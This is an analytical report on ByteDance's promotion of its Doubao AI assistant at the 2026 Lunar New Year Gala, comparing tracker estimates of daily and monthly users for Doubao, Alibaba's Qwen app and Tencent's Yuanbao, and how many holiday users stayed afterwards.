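ByteDance's Douyin had been a Gala partner in 2019 and 2021, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. In 2026, Tencent at first declined to take part, and Alibaba hesitated because the Qwen app was so new, according to Deep News' *AI Battle Heats Up During Horse Year Spring Festival*. ByteDance moved quickly, and Alibaba turned to the regional galas.

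ByteDance, a cloud partner of the Lunar New Year gala, also got Doubao into the show itself. In the sketch "Grandma's Favorite", a grandmother takes a picture with her phone and asks Doubao a question before she greets her visiting grandson. Stock News' *AI Takes Center Stage at Horse Year Gala with "Doubao" Cameo* (2026) also describes a "Doubao Interpretation" panel below the live stream, which explained the symbolism of some performances, such as the fish that swam beside the performers in a segment from Yibin in Sichuan. Doubao's speech recognition subtitled the stream on Douyin, and its language model helped the robots on stage hold a conversation.

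Other acts used ByteDance's video model, Seedance 2.0. About a month before the show, the directors asked Volcano Engine to animate an ink painting of horses in the style of the modern master Xu Beihong. According to Cheng, in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*, Seedance 2.0 was then only about 30% of the way through its training, and the engineers couldn't guarantee a result. They created key images and built the motion around them, sometimes making 100 or more versions a week. The finished sequence lasted about a minute. The model's video resolution was much lower than the broadcast required, so the engineers also had to enlarge the pictures with separate software.

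After one sequence of moving paintings and historical figures, the hosts revealed that Doubao's models had generated the images. When the hosts encouraged viewers to try the app, viewers had seen the technology at its best, after weeks of work by engineers.

### Greetings, cash and robots

The hosts repeatedly suggested using Doubao to write New Year greetings and make festive profile pictures. These suggestions suited the evening because many viewers were going to send greetings to relatives anyway and didn't need to be told why they might want an AI's help.

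The first cash draws began on 13 February, before the Gala, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. Users opened a page called "Doubao Celebrates New Year", made a greeting, portrait, avatar, blessing card or video, and entered a draw for cash they could withdraw. Most users who reported their winnings got between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, often 1.66 or 1.88 yuan. A few posted screenshots showing wins of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan. The top prize was 8,888 yuan.

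The New Year's Eve broadcast included three rounds of prize draws for gadgets and more cash. The gadgets included DJI drones, 3D printers and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. According to Caixin, winners of the car prizes received the use of an Audi E5 Sportback or a Mercedes-Benz CLA, but not ownership of it.

Both cars had an assistant that ran on Doubao's model, and the Unitree robots used the model to understand and produce speech. The prizes therefore advertised ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, as well as the app. Zhang and Xing reported that 90% of China's mainstream car brands used Volcano Engine's services. Cheng suggested that a good experience with Doubao might influence a company's choice of cloud provider, which would give ByteDance a reason to promote a free app through Volcano Engine.

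If 100 million people had entered the draws, about one in 1,000 would have won a gadget, whereas Alibaba's vouchers did not depend on luck. But a robot attracts more attention than a voucher for a cup of tea, and ByteDance did not have to buy one for everyone. ByteDance also had less need for people to recruit their friends, because a television host could invite the audience to open Doubao. Yuanbao, Baidu and the Qwen app relied on links that WeChat could block.

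### What do the 1.9 billion interactions cover?

ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao, including more than 100 million greetings and more than 50 million avatars. Sources differ on whether the total covers only the broadcast or the whole day. Pan and Goh wrote that Doubao handled over 1.9 billion queries during the show. Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* and the lawyer Barbara Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* also place the interactions during the broadcast. Nikkei Asia, citing Doubao's own statement, gives 1.9 billion as the total for 16 February.

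The figures probably cover the whole day rather than the Gala alone. Caixin reported that ByteDance disclosed the greetings and avatars on 17 February as totals for New Year's Eve, which agrees with Nikkei Asia's version of the statement. Cheng also gives the 1.9 billion for New Year's Eve, but adds that the company provided its figures during the programme, when the day might not have been over. These accounts are still compatible, because the Gala began at 8 p.m. and lasted almost five hours, so a total announced near the end could have covered all of the 16th. A journalist who heard it then could easily have mistaken it for a count of the show alone.

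Spread over 24 hours, 1.9 billion interactions come to about 22,000 a second. If they had all happened during the show, the average would have been more than 100,000 a second. The actual rate during the broadcast was probably between the two.

"Queries" may also be too narrow a word for the total, which Dao Insights describes as including everything from tapping on a prompt to generating a response. Greetings and avatars made up only about 8% of it. The rest probably included ordinary conversations and activity connected with the draws. At 100 million users, the average was 19 interactions each, but some of those may not have been questions.

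The 100 million greetings are better evidence that people used Doubao for something practical. But making a greeting was a way to enter the cash draws that began on the 13th, so some people may never have sent theirs.

### Serving the busiest minute

The load peaked at 9:46 p.m., after a host opened the second round of interaction. Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute. A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, and companies measure how much work their models do by counting tokens.

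The busiest minute of the Gala was only about 45% above Doubao's average workload in late December. Its language model was then processing an average of 63 trillion tokens a day, according to Zhang and Xing, or about 44 billion a minute. ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both the app and the model it sells to businesses, and the December figure includes both. If the Gala figure covers only the app, business use came on top of it. If it covers both, the app's surge may have partly made up for a drop in business use, which was probably low on the evening of a national holiday.

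Earlier Gala campaigns had far more interactions:

| Gala | App | What the company counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | WeChat | Shakes of a phone | 11 billion |
| 2021 | Douyin | Red-packet interactions | 70.3 billion |
| 2026 | Doubao | Interactions on New Year's Eve | 1.9 billion |

A red-packet request needs very little computing. The server checks whether the user has won and records the result. To make an avatar, though, a model has to carry out an enormous number of calculations, and it can't reuse the result for the next person.

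A Volcano Engine executive estimated that a red-packet request takes less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (trillion operations per second) and that an AI picture takes about ten. By that estimate, a picture is at least 100,000 times as demanding. Cheng's figure of "millions of times" would be correct only if a red-packet request used far less than the executive's upper limit. The comparison is rough because TOPS measures how fast a computer works rather than how much work a task involves. At 100,000 times the load, 50 million avatars would need as much computing as 5 trillion red-packet requests, about 70 times Douyin's total in 2021.

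To answer everyone promptly, a company needs enough chips for the busiest minute, even if many sit idle the rest of the time. It can manage with fewer by making some users wait, giving simple requests to a smaller model or pausing less urgent work. ByteDance knew in advance when the rush would come, because the draws took place during a scheduled broadcast. Alibaba had misjudged demand on its first day by a factor of 15, and its app broke down. Accounts of the Gala describe no similar failure at Doubao.

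### Seedance 2.0 and Doubao 2.0

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February and the Doubao 2.0 language model on 14 February, according to Reuters' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026). It also introduced an image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite, that month.

Seedance 2.0 offered the most visible improvement. With earlier video generators, people often had to plan each shot, make several clips and throw most of them away. ByteDance said the new model could turn a fairly simple request into 15 to 30 seconds of video, with matching sound and consistent characters. It also said that more than 80% of the model's clips were usable. An ordinary user could make a video greeting without knowing how to edit video. The model spread widely on Chinese social media and won praise abroad, including from Elon Musk. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: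 Wukong*, called it a "Black Myth moment" for Chinese AI.

ByteDance designed Doubao 2.0 for complex tasks with many steps, so it probably made less difference to people using the app for simple ones, such as writing a message to a relative. The company said the pro version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at roughly a tenth of the cost. The lower cost mattered more to businesses that paid for the model than to people who used the app for free.

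Reuters thought ByteDance had timed the release to guard against another holiday surprise from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did not release its expected new model during that period.

### What caused the surge?

The timing of Doubao's growth points most strongly to the Gala. AICPB dates Doubao's peak in daily users to the day of the show, and the peak in ByteDance's own data came just after a host invited people to take part. A general rise in interest would not explain a peak at that moment. Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), a machine-translated analysis in which "tofu buns" means Doubao, also found that the app's downloads overtook those of Yuanbao and the Qwen app after the Gala.

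The date probably helped too. Yuanbao and the Qwen app also peaked on New Year's Eve, according to AICPB data reported by Pan and Goh, although neither had Doubao's role in the show. People had greetings to write and time to spare, and the rival campaigns were still running, so some of Doubao's increase would have happened without the Gala. Even with the Gala, 100 million users would equal fewer than one in six of the 677 million viewers Chen reported.

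The effect of the prizes is almost impossible to separate from that of the broadcast, because ByteDance gave out the gadgets during the show, when people also had reason to open Doubao for a greeting. The cash draws of 13 to 15 February offer a partial test, since people could enter them before the Gala. They don't seem to have brought in a rush of new users. Diandian Data found that at times between 13 and 17 February, the medical assistant Afu had more daily downloads from Apple's store than Doubao did. But downloads leave out existing users who came back for the cash, so daily user counts for those three days would be a better test.

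ByteDance had attracted little attention in the giveaway contest until Seedance 2.0 came out, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance shows off its ChatGPT in the spring node* (2026). The publicity from the model may have made people more willing to open Doubao on the 16th, but it is a poor explanation for a jump within a single evening. Doubao was also already second in Apple's ranking two days before the model's release.

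Diandian Data credits Seedance with Doubao's growth after the holiday, when its downloads reached new highs. This is plausible, but those downloads also came after the app appeared on national television, in a show that featured work made with Seedance. Doubao had passed 200 million daily users by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), and one evening's broadcast in February can explain little of that total.

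The effect of promotion through Douyin is even harder to assess. According to Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*, ByteDance had placed Doubao in Douyin's private messages and beside its videos, so people could start using the assistant without looking for a separate app. This began well before the holiday, so it better explains Doubao's existing audience than its jump on the 16th. But Douyin also streamed the Gala, and viewers there may have responded to the host, to something in Douyin, or to both. ByteDance has not published its records of how users reached Doubao.

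Diandian Data reported that Doubao had an unusually high share of users over 50. A family television show or a popular video app could have attracted them, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

### Would Doubao have won anyway?

Doubao may not have needed a surge on New Year's Eve to finish first. On 6 February, before its cash draws, Seedance 2.0 or the Gala, it had about 81 million daily users by QuestMobile's count. This figure is calculated from a Reuters report that the Qwen app had reached 58 million that day, 23 million fewer than Doubao. QuestMobile's later peaks were 73.5 million for the Qwen app and about 40 million for Yuanbao, so Doubao would still have finished first if it had only kept its 81 million users.

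Doubao had gained much of that audience without a large campaign. A ByteDance insider said the company had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products that had reached 100 million daily users. KrASIA reported that popular photo tools had brought in millions of downloads a day.

AICPB's data, however, suggest that the Gala was probably decisive. They put Doubao's peak at about four times its early February level, which implies that it started with only about 25 million daily users. Yuanbao peaked at 50 million, so on those numbers Doubao would have lost to it without the surge.

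## How many people used Doubao on New Year's Eve?

Probably more than 100 million people used Doubao on 16 February 2026, and the number may have been close to 145 million. The lower figure comes from AICPB, the tracker cited in the Reuters story, and the higher one from QuestMobile. ByteDance could determine the number from its own records, but in its announcements about the evening it reported totals for interactions, greetings and avatars rather than people.

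The trackers disagree even more about the weeks before New Year's Eve. AICPB's figures show Doubao only slightly larger than Yuanbao in early February and the holiday making it much larger, whereas QuestMobile's show Doubao far ahead before the Gala began.

### The firms that count

AICPB takes its name from AI产品榜 (*AI chanpin bang*), "AI product ranking". It publishes a monthly ranking of AI websites with two Chinese technology outlets, 36Kr and 硅星人. The May 2026 ranking, described in 36Kr's *Claude奔10亿、DeepSeek破5亿、3D生成双雄飙升47%* (2026), was the 36th, so the series probably began in mid-2023. AICPB also ranks apps by monthly users. 财讯网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a promotional article about AI apps outside China, credits several such charts to AICPB.

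There is no known public account of who owns AICPB or how it estimates daily users. Pan and Goh called its data a private survey and gave no sample size or margin of error.

AICPB does not seem to measure everything itself. Pan and Goh cite its data for the figure of nearly 200 million orders placed through the Qwen app, but Alibaba announced the same total that week, and an outsider could hardly have counted the orders. AICPB's peak for Yuanbao, 50 million, also matches what Tencent had announced eight days earlier. AICPB may have reached that number independently or repeated Tencent's, so the match is only weak evidence that the number is right.

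QuestMobile is better known. According to its *Company Profile*, its legal name is Beijing Guishi Information Technology, and it sells data on app use to businesses. It keeps this data in a database called TRUTH, which it also names as a source in a report on smartphones. The number of phones behind the database does not appear to be public either.

Morgan Stanley, Nomura and the Michigan Public story all relied on QuestMobile's numbers for the holiday, so these accounts can't be used to confirm one another.

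### From a sample of phones to a national total

Trackers can't normally see the companies' own records, so they generally watch a large sample of phones, called a panel, and scale up the result. The data may come from software inside other apps or from people who have agreed to take part. If people open an app on 8% of the panel's phones on a given day, and a billion phones are in use, the estimate is 80 million daily users.

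With a random panel of a million phones, chance alone would usually move that estimate by less than a million people. A bigger danger is that the panel differs from the population. Suppose people under 40 own half of all phones, and 12% of them open the app, compared with 4% of older people. The right answer is still 80 million. But if people under 40 own 80% of the phones in the panel, the uncorrected estimate is 104 million.

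Trackers can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, provided they know which groups those are. That was harder on New Year's Eve, when a host on national television asked whole families to open Doubao. The people who responded may have differed from its usual users in ways the normal weights don't account for.

A panel also counts phones rather than people. The research firm iResearch counted 1.462 billion mobile devices in use each month in the first quarter of 2026 (*中国移动互联网流量季度报告*, 2026), 30% more than the 1.125 billion internet users in CNNIC's December survey. A panel could count a person twice if they opened Doubao on two phones, and it would miss a grandmother who used her grandson's phone.

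### What counts as using Doubao?

The holiday figures are for Doubao's mobile app, but people can also use Doubao on the web. Nomura warns in its monthly review of app use, *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), that trends in the apps may not match those on the web.

A ranking of AI assistants can reverse depending on whether it counts website visits or monthly phone users. In May 2026, DeepSeek's website had 541 million visits and Doubao's had 164 million, by AICPB's count. On phones, Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of the year and DeepSeek had 130 million, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). One person can account for many visits, but DeepSeek still looks much stronger on the web than on phones.

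Another tracker, Xsignal, adds app and web users together. *AI App半年考*, by the Beijing News journalists Du and Luo (2026), reports that Xsignal counted 528 million monthly users of Doubao in June. This is 146 million more than QuestMobile's figure. Web use is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if Doubao's site had about as many visits in June as in May, nearly every visit would have had to come from a different person who never opened the app. Timing may explain part of the gap, since QuestMobile's ranking covers the half-year, but the two trackers' counts of app users probably differ too.

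A tracker that counts only people who open the standalone apps also misses those who use Doubao inside Douyin or Yuanbao inside WeChat, two options that Michigan Public described. Counts of Ernie app users have the same gap. QuestMobile's ranking of AI apps leaves out the assistants that phone makers install on their own devices.

iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) counts people as active if they use a company's AI in an app, on the web or through an API, which lets a person's own software send requests to the model. It publishes an index instead of the number of users. A company with a score of 200 has twice the average daily audience of the companies on the list.

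ByteDance's figure of 1.9 billion interactions works out to an average of 13 per person with 144.5 million users, or 19 with 100 million. Both averages are equally plausible, so the figure can't show which tracker's estimate of users is closer. Some of the interactions may also have taken place inside Douyin.

### The highest day for each app

The table gives the most users each source reported for a single day.

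| Source | Doubao | Qwen app | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | More than 100 million (16 February) | 30 million (16 February) | 50 million (16 February) |
| QuestMobile | 144.5 million (16 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) | 40.5 million (16 February) |
| Diandian Data | About 100 million (16 February) | | |
| The company | | Slightly above QuestMobile's figure, according to Wu Jia | More than 50 million (announced 17 February) |

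The two main trackers don't necessarily contradict each other about Doubao, because 144.5 million is more than 100 million. Diandian Data likewise wrote that Doubao reached 100 million on New Year's Eve, which leaves open how far above that the app went.

QuestMobile's and AICPB's figures for the Qwen app do conflict. QuestMobile's peak is nearly two and a half times AICPB's and falls nine days earlier. The difference in dates can't fully explain the gap, even if AICPB looked only at the days around the holiday and so missed the rush for free tea on 7 February. According to Nomura, QuestMobile's daily figure for February as a whole was 38 million, apparently an average that includes the days before Alibaba's vouchers appeared. A month's average can't exceed its highest day, so AICPB's peak of 30 million is incompatible with QuestMobile's data whichever day it refers to.

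Wu's remark about Alibaba's internal count and the company's order totals both support QuestMobile here. The order totals would be surprisingly high for an app that never had more than 30 million daily users. But Alibaba had an interest in reporting a high number of users and did not publish an exact count.

Tencent's announcement supports AICPB's figure for Yuanbao, although AICPB may have taken that figure from Tencent. A company's count can be higher than a tracker's without either being wrong. Tencent didn't say whether its 50 million included people who used Yuanbao on the web or inside WeChat.

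AICPB therefore ranks Yuanbao second and the Qwen app third, while QuestMobile ranks them the other way round. Nikkei Asia reported that MoonFox, another Chinese data company, ranked them in the same order as AICPB, but gave no user numbers and did not say what MoonFox had measured.

The companies' own figures suggest that the Qwen app came second. It had more than 73 million users on its highest day, compared with the 50 million that Tencent announced for Yuanbao. The gap was probably smaller on New Year's Eve. If the days before the vouchers and the two days of the first rush are excluded from QuestMobile's February average, the Qwen app had about 43 million daily users over the rest of the month. That is only slightly more than QuestMobile's figure for Yuanbao's best day, so either app could have been second on 16 February by QuestMobile's data.

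### Did Doubao's audience really quadruple?

AICPB's fourfold rise implies that Doubao started from about 25 million daily users, which is very hard to believe. Pan and Goh gave early February figures for the other two apps but only the multiple for Doubao. QuestMobile counted about 84 million users on 10 February and, according to Wallstreetcn, an average of 179 million weekly users for the year so far. An app with 25 million users a day can reach at most 175 million people in a week, even if nobody opens it on more than one day. QuestMobile counted 155 million weekly users in December, before any of the campaigns, so with 25 million a day the average user would have opened Doubao on barely more than one day a week.

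Even a peak of 144.5 million users doesn't fit a fourfold increase. A quarter of that is about 36 million, less than half of the 84 million QuestMobile counted for 10 February. Quadrupling from 84 million would have given Doubao 336 million users, more than half of all the people in China who had used any generative AI in the previous six months.

QuestMobile's figures show a rise of 72%, from 84 million to 144.5 million. AICPB may have used a narrower count in early February, or Reuters may have misunderstood its data, but there is too little information to tell. Either way, the multiple is a poor basis for judging the campaign, and it is the only evidence that Doubao needed the Gala to finish ahead of Yuanbao.

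Doubao may also have passed 100 million in December 2025, as 36Kr and TechNode reported. The two reports may rely on the same insiders, and ByteDance stood to benefit from a high number, but the figure is close to what QuestMobile found in February.

The insiders' figure of 100 million is still 19% higher than QuestMobile's 84 million. The insiders may have been describing a record day. Some users may have left by February, when Tencent and Alibaba were paying people to try other assistants, or students may have used Doubao less once the school term ended. ByteDance may also count people whom QuestMobile misses, such as those on the web. A difference of this size would not be unusual, since Tencent's figure for Yuanbao was at least 23% higher than QuestMobile's.

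If ByteDance's internal count was also about a fifth higher than QuestMobile's on New Year's Eve, Doubao had more than 170 million users that day. This is a rough guess because it relies on comparisons across different apps and dates, but the actual number could be higher than QuestMobile's figure.

The claim that Doubao passed 100 million users because of the holiday is only partly right. By QuestMobile's count, the app was below that level on 10 February and far above it six days later. But if the December reports are correct, it had reached 100 million before. The holiday probably added about 60 million users for a day to an app that already had 80 to 100 million.

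### How a baseline changes the result

A growth rate depends as much on the starting number as on the peak. This is clearest with the Qwen app, where at least three starting numbers are in use, all connected with QuestMobile's data.

| Baseline | Daily users | Rise to 73.5 million | Users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, reported by Nomura | 5.7 million | About 1,190% | 67.8 million |
| 5 February, the day before the vouchers | 7.07 million | About 940% | 66.4 million |
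| "Before the event", reported by Morgan Stanley | 17 million | About 330% | 56.5 million |

The peak is the same in every row, yet the highest percentage is more than three times the lowest. The number of users added varies much less, from 56.5 million to 67.8 million, so it is a better measure of the vouchers' effect.

Morgan Stanley's baseline is probably a mistake. Wallstreetcn's summary gives 17 million as both the app's daily users before the campaign and its average weekly users for the year so far. Both could be true only if almost everyone who used the app in a given week opened it every day. A weekly audience of 17 million would fit 6 or 7 million daily users, so someone probably copied the weekly figure in place of the daily one.

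The choice of starting figure for the Qwen app changes which app gained the most. Doubao added 60.5 million daily users between 10 February and its peak. The Qwen app added 56.5 million if measured from the baseline of 17 million, which puts it second, or 66.4 million if measured from the count for 5 February, which puts it first. Nomura, which compared whole months instead of single days, also gave the Qwen app the largest gain, 32.7 million daily users between January and February.

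Yuanbao's measured growth also depends on the baseline date. QuestMobile's figures show it growing almost sixfold, from 7 million in January to 40.5 million, while AICPB's show it growing to two and a half times its starting level, from 20 million in early February to 50 million. Tencent started paying on 1 February, so AICPB's starting number probably includes people who had already come for the cash. The absolute gains are much closer, at 33.5 million and 30 million.

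### Where the counts agree

AICPB, QuestMobile and MoonFox all rank Doubao first, and Diandian Data calls it dominant in downloads and activity when Android phones are included. Every source that published a figure for New Year's Eve gives Doubao at least 100 million users.

At the peak, Doubao had about twice as many users as the runner-up in both main sets of data. The runner-up was Yuanbao in AICPB's estimates and the Qwen app in QuestMobile's.

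AICPB and QuestMobile also agree that both rivals more than doubled their daily users, so the money clearly got people to open the apps. Even by the lowest estimates, Yuanbao rose from 20 million to 50 million and the Qwen app from under 10 million to 30 million.

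## Did the new users stay?

Doubao had 181 million daily users on 30 September 2026 by QuestMobile's count, more than on New Year's Eve. The Qwen app had 29 million that day, about four times as many as before it began offering vouchers but well under half of its peak. Yuanbao had lost nearly all of the daily users it had gained by early March.

### The week after New Year's Eve

All three apps in AICPB's survey lost daily users after 16 February, according to Pan and Goh. Yuanbao fell most sharply. The Qwen app fell least, from 30 million to 22 million by 21 February, or 73% of its peak. It had started the month with fewer than 10 million, so at least 60% of the gain remained after five days.

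AICPB credited the Qwen app's focus on practical, everyday uses. But 21 February was still part of the holiday, people could still order with a voucher, and five days is too short to show that anyone had formed a habit.

Daily totals can't show whether the same people came back, either. If an app has 30 million users on Monday and 22 million on Saturday, 8 million people may have left, or all 30 million may have left while 22 million others arrived. To measure retention directly, a company has to follow the people who joined on a given day and count how many open the app a week or a month later. None of the four companies appears to have published such a count for its holiday newcomers, so the evidence consists of changes in totals.

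Morgan Stanley, using QuestMobile's data, also ranked the Qwen app first for retention. In its report, which Wallstreetcn summarized on 3 March, the bank found that Qwen's daily user count was still well above its earlier level, but warned that this might be partly due to the vouchers, which Alibaba had extended to that day. Doubao's count had fallen noticeably from its peak but settled above its starting level of 84 million. Yuanbao's was almost back to where it had started.

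Morgan Stanley's comparison was unfair to Yuanbao because, by most accounts, Tencent had ended its giveaway on 17 February, while the other app's was still running.

### Shorter visits

The average user also spent less time in each app. Doubao's users averaged 10.2 minutes a day before the campaign and 8.7 minutes in the week of 16 to 22 February, a fall of 15%. Yuanbao's average fell by about 32%, from an implied level of about 9.5 minutes in January to about 6.5 minutes over three weeks in February. The Qwen app's average fell the most, by half.

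Doubao's earlier users may not have changed their behaviour. For example, if the app averaged 110 million users a day that week, and 84 million of them still spent 10.2 minutes each, the other 26 million would have spent just under four minutes each. The holiday may also have reduced use, since people away from work and school probably have fewer questions for an assistant.

Morgan Stanley took the larger fall in Yuanbao's average time per user as a sign that its newcomers were not very engaged. But newcomers made up far more of Yuanbao's audience than of Doubao's, so they pulled its average down further. If Yuanbao had 25 million daily users in February, and the 7 million it had in January still averaged 9.5 minutes, the newcomers averaged more than five minutes. Some of that time went on cash draws, so it is weak evidence of interest in the assistant.

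### What happened after the vouchers expired?

The Beijing News publishes monthly counts from Xsignal that cover the period after 3 March. The table combines the half-year review by Du and Luo, their report on July, and the August figures from Du, Luo and Ren (2026), in *AI应用月报*. Doubao's January figure, the Qwen app's June figure, and Yuanbao's February and July figures are calculated from the percentage changes in those articles.

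| Xsignal, app and web, 2026 | Doubao | Qwen app | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 330 million | 72 million | |
| February | | 322 million | About 130 million |
| March to May | About 500 million | 170–190 million | |
| June | 528 million | About 207 million | 79 million |
| July | 529 million | 177 million | About 74 million |
| August | 553 million | 175 million | 68 million |

The Qwen app lost more than 40% of its monthly users after February, so Morgan Stanley was right to be cautious. March is a poor test of whether users stayed, because someone who used their last voucher on 2 March counts as a user for the whole month. April and May are better tests, although some vouchers may have been valid until 30 April. The remaining audience stayed between 170 and 190 million and rose in June, rather than shrinking again once the vouchers expired, which suggests that these users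 were not staying only for the vouchers.

In August the app had 103 million more monthly users than in January, or about 41% of the 250 million it had gained in February. By QuestMobile's count, it kept about a third of its gain in daily users. They rose from 7 million on the day before the vouchers to a peak of 73.5 million, then fell to 29 million on 30 September, according to Yang Liang (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. The monthly share is higher because the monthly count includes people who open the app only occasionally.

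Du and Luo concluded that some of the people who arrived over the holiday had stayed. This is plausible, but the app's use months later can't all be attributed to the campaign. The companies kept advertising their assistants, and Alibaba added more services to the Qwen app, including Taobao's full catalogue in May. The app was also new and might have grown quickly without any vouchers. The user total would include anyone who first tried it in June after seeing an advertisement, as well as people who stayed after getting a free tea in February.

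The Qwen app's drop of nearly 15% in July looks partly seasonal. Du and Luo found that 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users that month. DeepSeek fell by 16% and 豆包爱学, a study app from ByteDance, fell by 40%, which suggests that the school holidays contributed. But the Qwen app did not recover in August, and QuestMobile counted fewer users in September, when pupils were back at school, than in the first half of the year. The app seems to have stopped growing, though it still has far more users than at the start of the year.

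Xsignal lists the Alibaba app that gave out the vouchers under its Chinese name, 千问 (Qianwen). The same ranking includes a small, separate Alibaba product under the English name Qwen, whose monthly users fell from 10.3 million to 8.7 million in July. The Beijing News reported that drop in a headline.

### Why are Xsignal's totals higher than QuestMobile's?

QuestMobile's series covers mobile apps only:

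| QuestMobile, app only, 2026 | Doubao | Qwen app | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 345 million | | |
| May or June | 382 million | 167 million | 130 million |
| September | 419 million | 158 million | 123 million |

The middle row's date is uncertain. TechNode dates QuestMobile's total of 499 million users of stand-alone AI apps to May, while *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (Yang Liang, 2026) dates it to June. The figures for the individual apps could belong to either month. The consultancy Sinolytics used QuestMobile's data to show that in March Doubao had roughly twice as many users as the second-largest app. That would put the second-largest app, presumably Qwen, at about 170 million, close to its later figures.

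The two trackers' mid-year counts for Doubao differ by 146 million users, and web use explains less than half of that gap. Xsignal's half-year review, published in Huxiu's *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告* (2026), gives Doubao 468 million users in the app alone, so the web added 60 million. The other 86 million of the gap come from how the two trackers estimate app use, and possibly in part from different dates. If QuestMobile's 382 million was for May, the 13.8 million users that TechNode says Doubao added in June would narrow the gap a little.

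The two trackers' counts are much closer for the Qwen app. Huxiu reports that Xsignal counted 180 million users in June for the app alone, 13 million more than QuestMobile, and the web added about 27 million. Comparing Xsignal's combined June total of 207 million with QuestMobile's September count of 158 million would therefore make it seem that the app had lost nearly a quarter of its users over the summer. By QuestMobile's counts alone, it lost about 5%.

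### Did Doubao's growth come from the holiday?

In February AICPB predicted that Doubao and Yuanbao would struggle to keep their users. But QuestMobile counted 181 million daily Doubao users on 30 September, 25% more than at the New Year's Eve peak and more than double the number before the Gala. That day may not be typical, though TechNode had reported a week earlier, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, that Doubao had passed 200 million. A gap of this size is not surprising, since earlier reports from inside ByteDance were also higher than QuestMobile's estimates.

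The timing of this growth suggests that the Gala helped. By Xsignal's count, Doubao's monthly audience rose by about half between January and March, from roughly 330 million to 500 million, and then by only about a tenth over the next five months. But ByteDance also released its Seedance 2.0 video model in February, and monthly totals can't separate its effect from the Gala's.

In QuestMobile's data, more of the growth came later, with 74 million (21%) more monthly users in September than in March. New Year's Eve is unlikely to have drawn in people who first opened Doubao in August, except through friends and relatives who had kept using it.

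Publicity doesn't seem to explain the later growth very well. The Beijing News and Xsignal also rank AI apps by how much media attention they receive. According to Du and Luo, Doubao led this ranking for nine straight months up to March, but slipped to second in April and third in May and June. Its monthly users still reached a record in June. The Qwen app ranked first from April to August, yet its audience was smaller in August than in June.

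Doubao also benefited from a growing market. QuestMobile counted 546 million users of stand-alone AI apps in September, 82% more than a year earlier. About three-quarters of them used Doubao. Doubao's users made up about a third of China's 1.28 billion mobile internet users, according to Guandian New Media's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). Even so, Doubao was only ByteDance's third-largest app, because Hongguo, a free short-drama app, had overtaken it with 430 million users.

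### Yuanbao and Ernie

Yuanbao's monthly users fell by almost half between February and August. Xsignal's February total is about 130 million. Tencent announced 114 million, which is reasonably close given that Xsignal includes web users and counts the whole month. The app had dropped below 100 million by June, and it lost about another 7% of its users in July and 8% in August.

In August, Yuanbao still had about twice as many monthly users as in September 2025, when Caixin reported nearly 33 million. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure may come from a different tracker, but it suggests that Tencent gained some occasional users. This is compatible with Morgan Stanley's finding that the app had lost almost all of its added daily users, because occasional users add little to a daily count.

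Du and Luo thought Yuanbao's decline was better evidence about red packets than about Tencent's AI business as a whole, because the company had started putting more effort into WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. Tencent also cut its spending on Yuanbao, so some of the later loss of users may have been due to reduced advertising rather than to people who came for cash leaving late.

Baidu's assistant is again the hardest to track. Du and Luo placed it between 10 million and 100 million monthly users in June. That range, from Xsignal, is far below Baidu's own count, which includes use inside the search app. Xsignal's count rose in July and fell by 30% in August, but Du, Luo and Ren note that the August count was still 12% higher than June's. Baidu's cash offer had ended months earlier, so the red packets are unlikely to have caused these changes.

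### Who was ahead in the autumn?

QuestMobile's report of 3 November has the latest figures on how often people used each assistant. *National Business Daily* summarized them in *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). The monthly totals and the figures for minutes spent on Yuanbao come from the October report that Yang Liang described.

| September 2026 | Monthly users | Uses per user in the month | Minutes per user in the month |
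|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 419 million | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 123 million | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen app | 158 million | Fewer than 20 | |
| Ernie | | Fewer than 20 | |

Doubao led on users and frequency of use. DeepSeek, which was not one of the four companies in the holiday contest, led narrowly on time spent. The October report put DeepSeek's frequency at 64.9 uses instead of 65.9, but the difference doesn't change the order.

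The Qwen app had the second-largest audience, but people did not open it often. If 30 September was a typical day, about 18% of its monthly users opened it each day, compared with 43% of Doubao's. Qwen's average monthly user therefore opened the app on five or six days in September, and Doubao's on 13. This is consistent with people using Qwen when they want to buy something, as Alibaba intended, but also with many people having installed it and mostly forgotten about it.

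Yuanbao's remaining users opened it about twice as often as the Qwen app's users opened theirs, although Yuanbao had lost a larger share of its holiday audience. That larger loss probably helps explain the difference. When people who came only for cash stop using an app, the average frequency rises even if nobody else uses it more. The Qwen app kept more of its occasional users, who lower its average.

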